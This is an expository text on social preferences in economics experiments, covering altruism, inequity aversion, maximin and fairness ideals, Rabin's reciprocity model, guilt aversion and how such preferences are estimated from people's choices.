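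A linear altruist cares how much the recipient ends up with, but not who provides it. Around 1990, James Andreoni proposed that people also enjoy the act of giving itself, which he called a warm glow. In his model, a donor's utility depends on her own consumption, the total that everyone gives to a cause and, separately, the size of her own gift. If the government taxes a purely altruistic donor 10 dollars and passes the money to the charity she supports, she gives 10 dollars less. A donor who also wants the glow cuts her gift by less. In the running dilemma, a glow worth more than 2 dollars makes an otherwise selfish player cooperate whatever the other does. Warm glow does not readily explain why contributions did not rise when Struwe and colleagues doubled the return on a public good. The glow need not depend on how much good a gift does, but the doubling also cut the cost of contributing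 a unit from 0.6 to 0.2, which should have made giving for the glow more attractive.

### A weight that depends on who is ahead

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, let the weight on the other player's payoff depend on who has more:

Uᵢ = (1 − ρ)πᵢ + ρπⱼ if i is ahead,

Uᵢ = (1 − σ)πᵢ + σπⱼ if i is behind.

Their full function also includes a reciprocity term, which lowers both weights when the other player has misbehaved. Without that term, different ranges of ρ and σ describe different types of people.

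| Type | Weights | In the running prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | ρ = σ = 0 | Always defects |
| **Competitive** | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0, not both zero | Always defects |
| **Inequity-averse** | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | Cooperates only with a cooperator, and only if ρ ≥ 0.4 |
| **Welfare-minded** | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | Always cooperates if ρ ≥ 0.4 and σ ≥ 0.2 |

The Fehr-Schmidt function is the case in which ρ = β and σ = −α. A welfare-minded player wants everyone to have more, but cares more about those who have less than she does. If her σ is below 0.2 and her ρ is at least 0.4, she plays like an inequity-averse person and cooperates only with cooperators. Unlike inequity aversion, the model also allows for a player with a σ of 0.2 or more, who cooperates even with a known defector because the defector gains so much from it.

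Charness and Rabin had 467 participants, mostly students in Barcelona and Berkeley, play 29 short games designed to tell these types apart. In one of them, the chooser could take 400 units for each player, or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. (A hundred units were worth 1 dollar in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.) The second option leaves her behind, so its utility is

375(1 − σ) + 750σ = 375 + 375σ.

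The chooser values the option at 400 or more if σ ≥ 25/375 = 1/15. An inequity-averse player has a negative σ, so she values the option at less than 375 and never takes it. In the experiment, 48% of choosers in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley took it.

About half of these participants therefore made a choice that inequity aversion rules out. However, they gave up only 25 units to give the other player 350. Cooperating with a known defector in the running dilemma requires a σ three times as large as this choice does.

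People were more willing to sacrifice some of their own payoff to help the other player when doing so did not leave them behind. When they could either take 700 and leave the other player 200, or have 600 each, 73% chose 600 each. When they could either take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other player 700, only 33% chose the second option. In both cases, the sacrifice was 100 and the other player gained 400.

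Another game offered the chooser 200 for herself and 800 for the other player, or nothing for either. All 36 choosers took the 200. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70% would have chosen nothing for both, because anyone with an α above one third prefers that to the unequal split. Responders do reject such splits in ultimatum games, so they may be reacting to the proposer's conduct as well as to the gap. Charness and Rabin call this limited evidence, because few people rejected the same split even after the other player had passed up an equal one (9% in one game and 12% in another). Some participants did dislike being behind, or wanted to be ahead. When equality cost the chooser nothing, 31% chose 400 each over 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player.

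To compare the types, Charness and Rabin counted a choice as consistent with a type if any permitted ρ and σ could produce it, and they treated selfishness as a special case of every type. They also looked only at choices where a type permits a single option. These are the results for the two-player dictator games:

| | Selfish | Competitive | Inequity-averse | Welfare-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
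| **Choices consistent with the type** | 68% | 60% | 75% | 97% |
| **Correct when the type permits one option** | 64% | 53% | 46% | 87% |

The 97% figure is high partly because the welfare-minded type rules out so few choices. It made a definite prediction for only 62 of the 232 choices, compared with 106 for inequity aversion, but most of those 62 predictions were correct.

Charness and Rabin also estimated the average participant's weights from all 903 choices by second movers and dictators. If the weight must be the same whether she is ahead or behind, the best estimate is 0.21. With that weight, she would exploit cooperators and help defectors in the running dilemma. Letting the two weights differ improves the fit greatly and gives ρ = 0.423 when she is ahead and σ = −0.014 when she is behind, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average participant cares about people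 who have less and is roughly indifferent to the payoffs of people who have more, so the estimates don't favor either inequity aversion or welfare-mindedness over a simple concern for the poorer player. In the running dilemma, she cooperates only if she is about 90% sure that the other player will.

### What people do when giving is cheap or expensive

In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, so total payoff never changes. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens worth different amounts to the two players. For instance, a student might divide 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. The giver then loses half a point for each point the recipient gains, so the price of giving is 0.5. Each student made eight or eleven such decisions,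 at prices from 0.25 to 4.

Students gave away 23% of their tokens when the price of giving was 1, as in other dictator games. They gave 37% when the price was 1/4 and 8.5% when it was 4.

GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, tests whether choices are consistent. Roughly, someone who picks A when she could have had B should not later pick B when she could have had more than A. Only 18 students violated this or a related axiom, and only three did so by more than a trivial amount. In the eight-decision version, 78% of simulated students who chose at random violated the axioms. The real students therefore seem to have pursued a stable goal when they decided how much to give.

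To describe those goals, Andreoni and Miller fitted a utility function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Uᵢ = [aπᵢᵗ + (1 − a)πⱼᵗ]^(1/t).

Here a is the weight on one's own payoff, and t, which is at most 1, determines how readily the player trades one payoff for the other. At t = 1 the function is linear altruism. As t approaches minus infinity, the player comes to care only about the smaller of the two payoffs. Values of t in between allow a dictator to give a third or a fifth of the money, which linear models cannot explain.

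About 43% of the students made choices that exactly fitted one of three simple goals: keeping everything, equalising payoffs, or giving the tokens to whoever would gain more from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the other students to the nearest goal and estimated one function for each group. The last two columns below show how much these students would give according to those functions.

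| Goal | Fit exactly | Fit exactly or nearest | Tokens given at a price of 1 | Tokens given at a price of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 23% | 47% | 5% | 23% |
| **Equal payoffs** | 14% | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| **Largest total** | 6% | 22% | 28% | 78% |

When giving becomes cheaper, students who aim for the largest total give far more, while those who aim for equality give slightly less because fewer tokens are needed to close the gap. A group average would not show this difference. In the running dilemma, someone who cares only about the total payoff always cooperates, and someone who cares only about the smaller payoff does whatever the other player does.

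The fitted function never puts a negative value on another person's payoff, but some people do. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of the students fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person, and let them choose how much every token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person, giving up money to shrink the gap. Only one ever set the value to zero.

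### Equality, the total and the worst-off

A student who always equalises payoffs in a two-person game may dislike inequality or may want to help the poorer player. Three-person games can separate the two motives. For larger groups, Charness and Rabin write the utility of a welfare-minded player as

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)πᵢ + λ[δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (total payoff)],

where λ is the weight on social welfare and δ is the share of that weight that goes to the worst-off. Economists call the wish to raise the lowest payoff a maximin preference.

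Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, asked students in introductory economics courses in Berlin to choose among three ways of paying three people. In most of the games the chooser's own payoff was fixed, which took selfishness out of the decision. Three of the games, each with 30 choosers, gave these results (in German marks, with the chooser's payoff in the middle):

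| Chooser's position | Largest total | Intermediate | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle** | 16, **8**, 5 (70%) | 13, **8**, 3 (27%) | 10, **8**, 1 (3%) |
| **Richest** | 11, **12**, 2 (27%) | 8, **12**, 3 (20%) | 5, **12**, 4 (53%) |
| **Poorest** | 14, **4**, 5 (60%) | 11, **4**, 6 (7%) | 8, **4**, 7 (33%) |

In the first game, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that people will choose 10, 8 and 1, because narrowing the gap with the richest person matters more in the model than widening the gap with the poorest. One of 30 people chose it. The Bolton-Ockenfels model predicts 13, 8 and 3, which gives the chooser exactly a third of the total. Most people preferred the division that was best for both others. In a version where this division paid the chooser 7 marks when she could have had 9, 77% still chose it.

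The richest chooser has to choose between a larger total and a higher lowest payoff. Both inequity-aversion models predict payoffs of 11, 12 and 2 marks, but over half chose to give the poorest person 4 marks, even though this lowered the total and widened the chooser's lead over the others. For the poorest chooser, the lowest payoff is always her own 4 marks, so maximin preferences have no effect. Most of these choosers took the largest total, though a third chose the smallest, as inequity-averse or competitive people would.

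Engelmann and Strobel then analysed most of their games together. The total payoff and the lowest payoff both helped to predict choices, and the Fehr-Schmidt measures of inequality added nothing significant. When they left the lowest payoff out of the analysis, the Fehr-Schmidt measure became highly significant. This suggests that some apparent evidence for inequity aversion reflects a wish to help the worst-off.

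In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, which led to a published comment in 2006, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied that the results were partly due to the choice of participants. Economics and business students had chosen a subject in which efficiency is prized, and they learn in their first semester that it is desirable. According to Fehr and Charness, most of these students preferred a larger total to equality, while most students of other subjects and most junior bank employees preferred equality.

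The reply weakens the case for total payoff as a general motive. Teaching is unlikely to be the main reason, because Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of the course. Self-selection could be, but it does not easily explain why so many of the richest choosers gave up total payoff to help the poorest person. Nor does it explain away Charness and Rabin's result. Their Barcelona participants mostly studied economics or business, but the Berkeley participants came from many subjects and chose the 375 just as often. Still, both groups were mainly students, and general-population samples contain more inequity-averse people.

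### Fair shares when people produce the money

In all these games the experimenter supplies the money, and nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) had participants produce the money before dividing it. They gave 96 students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about 50 dollars) and let them invest some of it in two games. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, two students pooled what they had produced, and each proposed how to divide the total.

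Suppose that one student invests 200 kroner and produces 800, while her partner invests 100 and produces 200. There are at least three views of how to divide the 1,000 kroner fairly:

| Fairness ideal | Rule | First student's fair income | Estimated share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | Equal shares | 500 | 43.5% |
| **Liberal egalitarian** | In proportion to investment | 667 | 38.1% |
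| **Libertarian** | Each keeps what they produced | 800 | 18.4% |

A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, so she ignores the random rate of return. A libertarian lets both choices and luck affect people's shares. Someone who is inequity-averse over final earnings, after subtracting what each student invested, gives the first student 550 kroner because she invested 100 kroner more than her partner.

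Students also wanted money for themselves, so their proposals do not reveal their ideals directly. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals required. Nor do average offers help, since whatever an ideal takes from one partner it gives to the other, and the average fair offer is always half. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimated ideals and selfishness together, with the utility function

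Vᵢ = gy − bᵢ(y − fᵢ)²/(2X).

Here X is the total, fᵢ is the income the student considers fair for herself, g is the weight on money and bᵢ is the weight on fairness. She keeps y = fᵢ + gX/bᵢ, or everything if that exceeds the total. With the median weight on fairness, she keeps what she thinks fair plus 15% of the total. In the example, the first student would keep 650 kroner as a strict egalitarian and 950 as a libertarian. She would look almost entirely selfish as a libertarian, even with the same weight on fairness.

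The estimated shares have standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the ranking of the two larger groups is uncertain. Fehr and Charness report that when Cappelen's group later studied Norwegian and German students, only 22.5% were strict egalitarians and 35% were libertarians.

People might also pick whichever ideal lets them keep the most. In games where the ideals disagreed, doing so would have justified keeping 59% of the total on average instead of 50%. Students kept 73% in those games and 71% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

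Views about merit and luck differ greatly between countries. Fehr and Charness describe a study by Almås and colleagues in which 65,800 people in 60 countries could redistribute 6 dollars from a worker who had it all to one who had nothing. Participants accepted much more inequality when the richer worker had been more productive than when he had won a lottery. The difference was 26 points on the Gini scale, a standard measure of inequality. Libertarians made up almost three quarters of participants in India and China, but only 10 to 15% in Canada, Australia and Norway, where close to half distinguished merit from luck.

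The same study bears on the dispute about total payoff. In one version, every dollar given to the poorer worker cost the richer one 2 dollars. This raised the inequality people accepted by only 5 points, so most were willing to reduce the total to make the division fairer. However, they were dividing other people's money, and fairness ideals may matter less when people's own money is at stake. Fehr and Charness cite a study in which people who were selfish with unearned money were also selfish when someone had earned it, while 70% of altruists and 60% of inequity-averse people showed some concern for merit.

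Judgements of merit can be unfair. In several experiments that Fehr and Charness review, most participants rewarded actual performance even when they knew that the worse performer had faced weaker incentives and would otherwise have done much better.

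## Reciprocity: returning kindness and unkindness

Reciprocity is a willingness to pay to help those seen as kind and to hurt those seen as unkind. A reciprocal player considers how much money each person gets, what the other person did, and what else he could have done. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, distinguish this from reciprocal altruism, in which someone returns a favour only because doing so will bring future rewards, which a one-shot game with an anonymous stranger does not offer.

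### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, ran ultimatum games in which the proposer chose between two offers. In one game, she could propose 8 for herself and 2 for the responder, or 5 each. According to Fehr and Charness, responders rejected the 8–2 offer 44% of the time. In another, both options were 8–2, so she had no real choice, and the rejection rate fell to 18%.

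Outcome-based preferences cannot explain the difference, because in both games accepting gives the players 8 and 2 and rejecting gives both nothing. The responders who rejected an offer that the proposer could not avoid may have disliked the payoff gap itself. The other 26 percentage points of rejections look like a reaction to the proposer's conduct.

Sally Blount had separated the two motives differently in 1995, by letting a random device make some of the offers. Responders were more willing to accept a small offer from the device than from a person. Theo Offerman used the same idea in an experiment that Fehr and Charness describe. A person or a random device made a choice that either helped or hurt a second player, who could then give up 1 unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by 4. These are the shares of second players who rewarded help or punished harm:

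| | A person chose | A random device chose |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | 83% | 17% |
| **Help** | 75% | 50% |

The difference is statistically significant for harm but not for help, though with only 12 observations the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Utility that depends on beliefs

Whether an act is kind depends on what the person doing it expected to happen. In a psychological game, utility depends on the players' beliefs as well as on their actions. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, and *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) used them to model reciprocity in any two-player normal-form game.

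Rabin uses an example to show why a model of reciprocity has to include players' beliefs. Two players each choose between the opera and a boxing match. If they go to different events, both get 0. If they both go to the opera, player 1 gets 2X and player 2 gets X. If they both go to the boxing match, player 1 gets X and player 2 gets 2X.

Suppose player 2 goes to the boxing match. If player 1 thinks he expects to meet her there, he is doing what is best for both of them, and she goes too. If she thinks he expects her to be at the opera, he is giving up X to make her lose 2X. She may resent this enough to choose the opera, which leaves them both with nothing. Her best response to the same action therefore depends on what she thinks he expects. No utility function that depends only on the players' actions can produce this, because it would assign the same utilities to her two options in both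 cases.

### Fairness equilibrium

In Rabin's model, player i chooses an action while holding two beliefs: one about what player j is doing, and one about what j thinks i is doing. To measure how kind i is to j, take j's action as given and list the pairs of payoffs that i could bring about. Let πⱼʰ be the most that j could get and πⱼᵐⁱⁿ the least. Let πⱼˡ be the least that j could get from an efficient pair, meaning one that i could not improve for either player without making the other worse off. The equitable payoff is the midpoint

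πⱼᵉ = (πⱼʰ + πⱼˡ)/2,

and i's kindness to j is

fᵢ = (πⱼ − πⱼᵉ)/(πⱼʰ − πⱼᵐⁱⁿ).

Kindness ranges from −1 to ½. If i's choice makes no difference to j, it is zero. Player i estimates j's kindness to her, f̃ⱼ, with the same formula, using her beliefs about what j is doing and what he expects from her. Her utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + f̃ⱼ(1 + fᵢ).

She gains by being kind to j if she thinks he is kind, and unkind if she thinks he is unkind. The 1 in the bracket doesn't affect her choice. It means that being treated badly hurts, and that revenge can reduce the hurt but never produce a net gain. In a fairness equilibrium, both players maximise this utility and all their beliefs are correct.

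Multiplying the payoffs of the running prisoner's dilemma example by a stake X gives 5X, 3X, X and 0. If the other player cooperates, i can give him 3X by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The equitable payoff is 1.5X, so cooperating has a kindness of (3X − 1.5X)/3X = ½ and defecting has a kindness of −½. If the other player defects, i can give him 5X by cooperating or X by defecting. The equitable payoff is 3X, and the kindness values are again ½ and −½.

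| What both players expect | Other's kindness | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | ½ | 3X + ¾ | 5X + ¼ |
| **Mutual defection** | −½ | −¾ | X − ¼ |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 3X + ¾ ≥ 5X + ¼, that is, if X ≤ ¼. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stake, because defecting gives a higher material payoff and also hurts someone who is being unkind. It is never an equilibrium for one player to cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperator would rather defect too.

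Inequity aversion also turns the dilemma into a game with two equilibria when β is high enough. But the two models predict different behaviour if the rules force player 2 to cooperate. An inequity-averse player 1 with a β above 0.4 still cooperates, because she does not want to end up 5 ahead. In Rabin's model, player 1 defects, because player 2 had no choice and so was not being kind to her.

Reciprocity can also eliminate equilibria. In the game of chicken, each player dares or backs down. If only one dares, that player gets 2X and the other gets 0. If both back down, they get X each, and if both dare, they lose 2X each. For selfish players, one daring and the other backing down is an equilibrium. With Rabin's utility function, the player who backs down in that equilibrium would rather dare when X is below ¼, accepting a loss to hurt an unkind opponent.

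### Stakes and surplus equilibria

The ¼ has no meaning in dollars because Rabin did not specify the units of the money payoffs. Fehr and Charness write the model with a weight on the fairness term, here called θ. Mutual cooperation then requires X ≤ θ/4, so θ must be at least 4 in the original dilemma, where X = 1.

For any given θ, cooperation becomes impossible once the stake X is high enough, because the extra utility from fairness has a limit while the temptation to defect grows with X. Rabin considers this realistic. He expects most responders to reject 10 cents out of 1 dollar, and the vast majority to accept 1 million dollars out of 10 million. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, by contrast, stakes never matter, because multiplying all payoffs by X multiplies every utility by X.

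Rabin analyses a monopolist who names a price while a customer names the most she will pay. If production costs nothing, this is the simultaneous ultimatum game with the monopolist as proposer. For a sum M, his formula implies that the smallest share the responder can receive in an equilibrium with agreement is θ/(θ + 2M). If θ is 6.67, this share is a realistic 25% of 10 dollars but only 0.8% of 410 dollars. A responder with this θ would never give up more than 3.33 dollars to punish anyone. Responders do reject fewer offers when the sum is large, as Rabin's model predicts, but the decline is much more gradual.

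More strangely, the same calculation implies that an offer of half is unkind if the responder will accept nothing less. The proposer could have given her more, and half is the least she could get from an accepted offer.

Multiple equilibria are a further difficulty. Rabin proves that every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, as long as the kindness function is continuous. The version above can be discontinuous, but he shows that a slight change makes it continuous. Some of the hostile equilibria are hard to believe. In the game with offers of 8–2 and 5–5, suppose the responder plans to reject 8–2 and accept 5–5. By the formulas above, a proposer with a θ of 5 or more may offer 8–2, knowing that the responder will reject it, to punish her for that plan. Fehr and Charness ask why anyone would make such an offer, or see the rejection of an unfair offer as hostile.

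### Responding to the kind of person

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, avoids beliefs about beliefs. Each player has a fixed level of altruism, a, between −1 and 1, which others cannot observe. In a two-player game, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ + [(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)]πⱼ,

where λ measures how much i's concern for j depends on what sort of person j is. If λ is zero, this is linear altruism. If it is positive, people treat someone better when they believe him to be altruistic, and they infer this from what he does. A greedy demand is a sign of a spiteful person. A proposer who has no choice reveals nothing about herself, which would explain why fewer responders reject an unavoidable 8–2 offer.

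Levine estimated the mix of types from the last of ten rounds of ultimatum games in four countries, after grouping similar demands:

| Demand out of 10 dollars | Share of proposers | Accepted | Type | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 100% | Altruistic | 0.29 |
| 6 | 52% | 82% | Normal | −0.22 |
| 7 | 20% | 65% | Spiteful | −0.90 |

He used data from another game to set the altruists' coefficient at 0.29, and he set λ at 0.45. With these values, a normal player puts a weight of −0.43 on the payoff of someone known to be spiteful, but only −0.06 on the payoff of a known altruist.

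The data are inconsistent with λ = 0. The acceptance rates imply that normal responders are indifferent between accepting and rejecting 3 dollars, so if λ were 0, their altruism would satisfy 3 + 7a = 0, giving a = −3/7. But an equally spiteful proposer would prefer demanding 7 dollars, with an expected utility of 3.71, to demanding 6, with an expected utility of 3.43, and most proposers demanded about 6.

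Levine then applied the same types to the last round of a public-goods experiment. The model predicts that nobody contributes at a marginal return of 0.3. At a return of 0.75, it predicts that the altruists contribute everything and the others nothing, for an average of 28%. In groups of four and ten, actual contributions were 0% and 7% at the low return, and 29% and 24% at the high return. This fit is better than that of inequity aversion with parameters taken from ultimatum games, but most contributors gave only part of their endowment, and they had played with the same group throughout.

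Levine's model predicts that everyone defects in the running prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate, a player must put a weight of at least ¼ on her partner's payoff if he defects and ⅔ if he cooperates. In a simultaneous game she has learned nothing about him, and Levine's altruists put a weight of only about 0.13 on a random stranger's payoff. Like the Fehr-Schmidt model, this one fits the behavior of experienced players but doesn't explain why first-time players cooperate.

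### Replies to earlier moves

In Rabin's model, players judge each other's kindness once, before anyone moves. This is a problem when one player responds to another, because a second mover who expected defection but sees cooperation should change her opinion of the first mover's kindness. In 2004 Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the model to games with several moves and any number of players. In their version, players update their beliefs, and therefore their judgements of kindness, at each step. This explains why many second movers in a sequential prisoner's dilemma cooperate if and only if the first mover did.

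Falk and Fischbacher combine reciprocity with inequity aversion. In their model, the kindness of an offer is the payoff difference it creates multiplied by an intention factor. An offer of 8–2 leaves the responder 6 behind. If the proposer could have offered 5–5, the factor is 1 and the kindness is −6. If she had no alternative, the factor is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. A person whose factor is 0 in that case cares about payoff gaps only when someone else chose to create them. Unlike Rabin's model, Falk and Fischbacher's allows for the 18% who rejected an unavoidable offer.

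### Guilt about letting someone down

Rabin admits that his model misses one plausible kind of cooperation. Suppose two partners can split their profits now and get 5 each, or player 1 can leave her money in the project and trust player 2, who will then have 12 to share equally or keep. In Rabin's model, player 2 keeps everything. Player 1 trusted him in order to earn 6 instead of 5, so he has no kindness to return.

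Guilt aversion, a dislike of disappointing people's expectations, gives player 2 a reason to share. In Dufwenberg's formulation, keeping the money gives him a utility of 12 − γτ, where γ is his sensitivity to guilt and τ is his estimate of the probability that player 1 assigns to his sharing. He shares if γτ ≥ 6. In the running dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gives a utility of 5 − γτ, so a player cooperates with a cooperator if γτ ≥ 2. Guilt aversion, like reciprocity, makes utility depend on beliefs about beliefs, but it does not require the other person to have been kind. It also cannot explain why people pay to hurt others.

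Gary Charness and Dufwenberg tested the idea with a similar trust game in which player 2 could first send a message. Fehr and Charness report that when player 2 promised to share, 79% of first movers trusted and 79% of second movers shared. Without a promise, the figures were 37% and 33%. Second movers who shared also believed that player 1 had a higher expectation of sharing (67%, against 43% for those who kept the money). Guilt aversion predicts this, but people who intend to share may simply assume that others expect it of them.

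To get round this problem, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremnitzer varied the expectations at random. After player 1 had decided to trust, a draw set the probability that player 2 would be able to share at either 5/6 or 1/6, and both players learned the result. The higher probability raised player 2's beliefs about what player 1 expected, whatever the message had been, but it made player 2 more likely to share only if he had promised to. Expectations seem to matter when a person has helped to create them, so guilt aversion is hard to separate from a sense that one should keep one's word.

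### Conditional cooperation in groups

In public-goods games, many people contribute more when others do, which economists call conditional cooperation. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured it in 2001 by asking each participant how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other group members. For one randomly chosen member of each group, these answers determined her actual contribution. About half of the participants gave more as the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

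Linear altruism does not predict such schedules, because an altruist's gift does the group as much good when others give nothing as when they give a lot. Reciprocity predicts them, and so does inequity aversion if m + β is above 1, because a player who matches the others avoids being behind or ahead. The experiment therefore confirms the behaviour but does not show whether reciprocity or inequity aversion causes it.

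Reciprocity also has no clear meaning in a group. Rabin points out that someone who faces both contributors and free riders cannot reward the contributors without also rewarding the free riders, since everyone benefits equally from the pool. His two-player model does not resolve this. The targeted punishment described earlier solves the problem by letting cooperators hurt free riders without withdrawing their own contributions.

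### Why kindness gets a weaker response

In many experiments, people punish unkindness more reliably than they reward kindness. Charness had participants in the role of workers choose a costly level of effort after an employer or a random device had set their wage. Workers put in less effort for a low wage if the employer had chosen it than if the device had. They put in more effort for high wages, with little difference between the two cases. Fehr and Charness take this as a sign that the extra effort came from a dislike of being ahead of the employer, and that little of it came from gratitude.

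Field experiments show a similar asymmetry. Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe advertised a short job with a projected wage of 15 euros an hour. Compared with workers who received the expected 15 euros, those who received only 10 produced 21% less throughout, while those who received 20 produced about the same. In a study by Uri Gneezy and John List, workers who unexpectedly received 20 dollars an hour instead of 12 produced 27% more in the first 90 minutes, but the effect had disappeared by the afternoon.

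These results may reflect how workers respond to money more than how they respond to kindness. In another experiment by Kube and colleagues, a surprise bonus of 7 euros raised productivity by about 5%, whereas a thermos bottle of the same value raised it by about 25%. Workers may see a bottle as a gift but a higher wage as a mistake or a sign that the employer is rich. Fehr and Charness complain that few researchers ask participants whether they found an act kind. Without that information, a lack of response to a generous wage could mean that people do not reward kindness or that they saw no kindness to reward. Offerman measured emotions and found that intentional harm made people feel much worse than accidental harm, but intentional help made them feel no better than accidental help.

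In a laboratory study, Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels used simultaneous games in which one player had two options and the other had six. They found no positive reciprocity and only weak evidence of negative reciprocity. Fehr and Charness reply that hardly anyone could work out from such a complicated payoff table whether the other player was being kind. That is a reasonable defence of reciprocity as a motive, but it counts against Rabin's model as a description of how people play normal-form games, because the model assumes that players make this calculation.

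Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest studied a representative sample of the Dutch population, using ultimatum games with both chosen and random offers, and concluded that inequity aversion tends to matter more than perceived intentions. Fehr and Charness know of no other study of how reciprocity varies across a broad population. Anthropologists have found that people in many non-Western societies give intentions much less weight when they judge a harmful act.

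## Measuring social preferences in people

In the running prisoner's dilemma, raising a player's β from 0.39 to 0.41 changes his response to a cooperator from defection to cooperation. Economists can't observe β directly, so they write down a utility function and look for the parameter values that best fit people's choices, a method called structural estimation.

### From choices to parameters

The simplest method is to find two options between which a person is indifferent. Blanco and colleagues gave each participant 21 choices between an unequal division (20 pounds for herself and nothing for the other player) and an equal one, which rose from 0 to 20 pounds each. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the unequal division is worth 20 − 20β to her, and an equal division of x pounds each is worth x. If she is indifferent at x, then β = 1 − x/20. The average participant switched to the equal division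 at about 11 pounds, which implies a β of 0.45. An ordinary dictator game would be less useful because, in the linear model, it shows only whether β is above or below one half.

The same participants also stated which offers they would accept in an ultimatum game over 20 pounds. Accepting s pounds gives a utility of s − α(20 − 2s), so a responder who is indifferent at s has α = s/(20 − 2s), which is 0.75 at 6 pounds. A responder who rejects even 9 pounds has an α above 4.5, but it can't be determined more precisely from this game.

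A single mistaken choice can change the estimate of a person's social preferences. Blanco and colleagues dropped from their analysis the 11 of 72 participants who had no unique switching point or no unique minimum offer.

More choices per person allow richer utility functions. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits extended Andreoni and Miller's method by letting each dictator divide money under 50 randomly drawn budgets. That is enough to estimate the function [aπᵢᵗ + (1 − a)πⱼᵗ]^(1/t) for each person separately. If p is the price of giving, a dictator with this function chooses payoffs in the ratio

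πⱼ/πᵢ = [(1 − a)/(pa)]^(1/(1 − t)).

Two dictators may both give a third of the money when the price of giving is 1. When the price falls to 1/4, the one with t = −1 spends 20% of her budget on the other person, because that equalises their payoffs, while the one with t = ½ spends 67%. A dictator's response to price therefore reveals t, which a single dictator game cannot do. These experiments never let a dictator pay to make the other person poorer, so they cannot detect spite or a dislike of having less than the other person.

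Rudolf Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test (2015) can detect both. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) describes a version in which every question offers a choice between 10 for each player and an unequal alternative. The alternative gives the other player a fixed amount above 10 in half of the lists and a fixed amount below 10 in the other half. The chooser's own payoff in the alternative changes from one question to the next.

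Suppose the other player would get 16. A participant who is indifferent when the alternative pays her x has x − α(16 − x) = 10, so

α = (x − 10)/(16 − x).

If she needs 11 to make up for being behind, her α is 0.2. If she would accept 9, her α is −1/7, because she would give up 1 so that the other player gains 6. Her choices in the lists where the other player gets less than 10 determine β in the same way.

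A person counts as inequity-averse if α and β are both positive, selfish if both are zero, altruistic if α ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0 (not both zero), and spiteful if α ≥ 0 and β ≤ 0 (not both zero).

### Allowing for error

People do not always choose the same way when they face the same question twice. A model in which everyone always maximises utility cannot explain this unless they are exactly indifferent. Random-utility models assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. In the logit version, the probability of choosing A over B is

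1/(1 + e^(−μ(U_A − U_B))),

where μ measures how strongly utility guides choices. At μ = 0 the person is tossing a coin. As μ grows, she almost always takes the better option.

Suppose a dictator faces two questions ten times each. In the first, she can keep 10 dollars and leave the other player nothing, or they can have 6 dollars each. In the second, the equal option is only 4 dollars each. The utility advantage of equality is 6 − (10 − 10β) = 10β − 4 in the first question and 10β − 6 in the second. If she chooses equality eight times in the first and four times in the second, the logit formula gives

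μ(10β − 4) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386,

μ(10β − 6) = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2μ = 1.792, so μ is about 0.90 and β about 0.55. When there are more questions than parameters, usually no values fit exactly. Researchers then choose the values that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

They can also compare this fit with that of a selfish player. If β is zero, equality is always the worse option, yet she chose it 12 times out of 20, so the selfish model fits best when it assumes she chose at random (μ = 0). Her choices are about eight times as probable with the first set of values, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

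### Sorting people into types

With only a few choices per person, individual estimates are unreliable. Pooling everyone's choices gives a precise estimate, but of an average person who may resemble nobody. Mixture models are a compromise in which the researcher assumes a small number of types, each with its own parameters, and estimates those parameters together with each type's share of the population. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. Suppose type 1 makes up 40% of the population and type 2 makes up 60%. If a type 1 person would make the choices we observed with probability 0.02, and a type 2 person with probability 0.001, then the probability that the person who made them is type 1 is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0006), or 93%.

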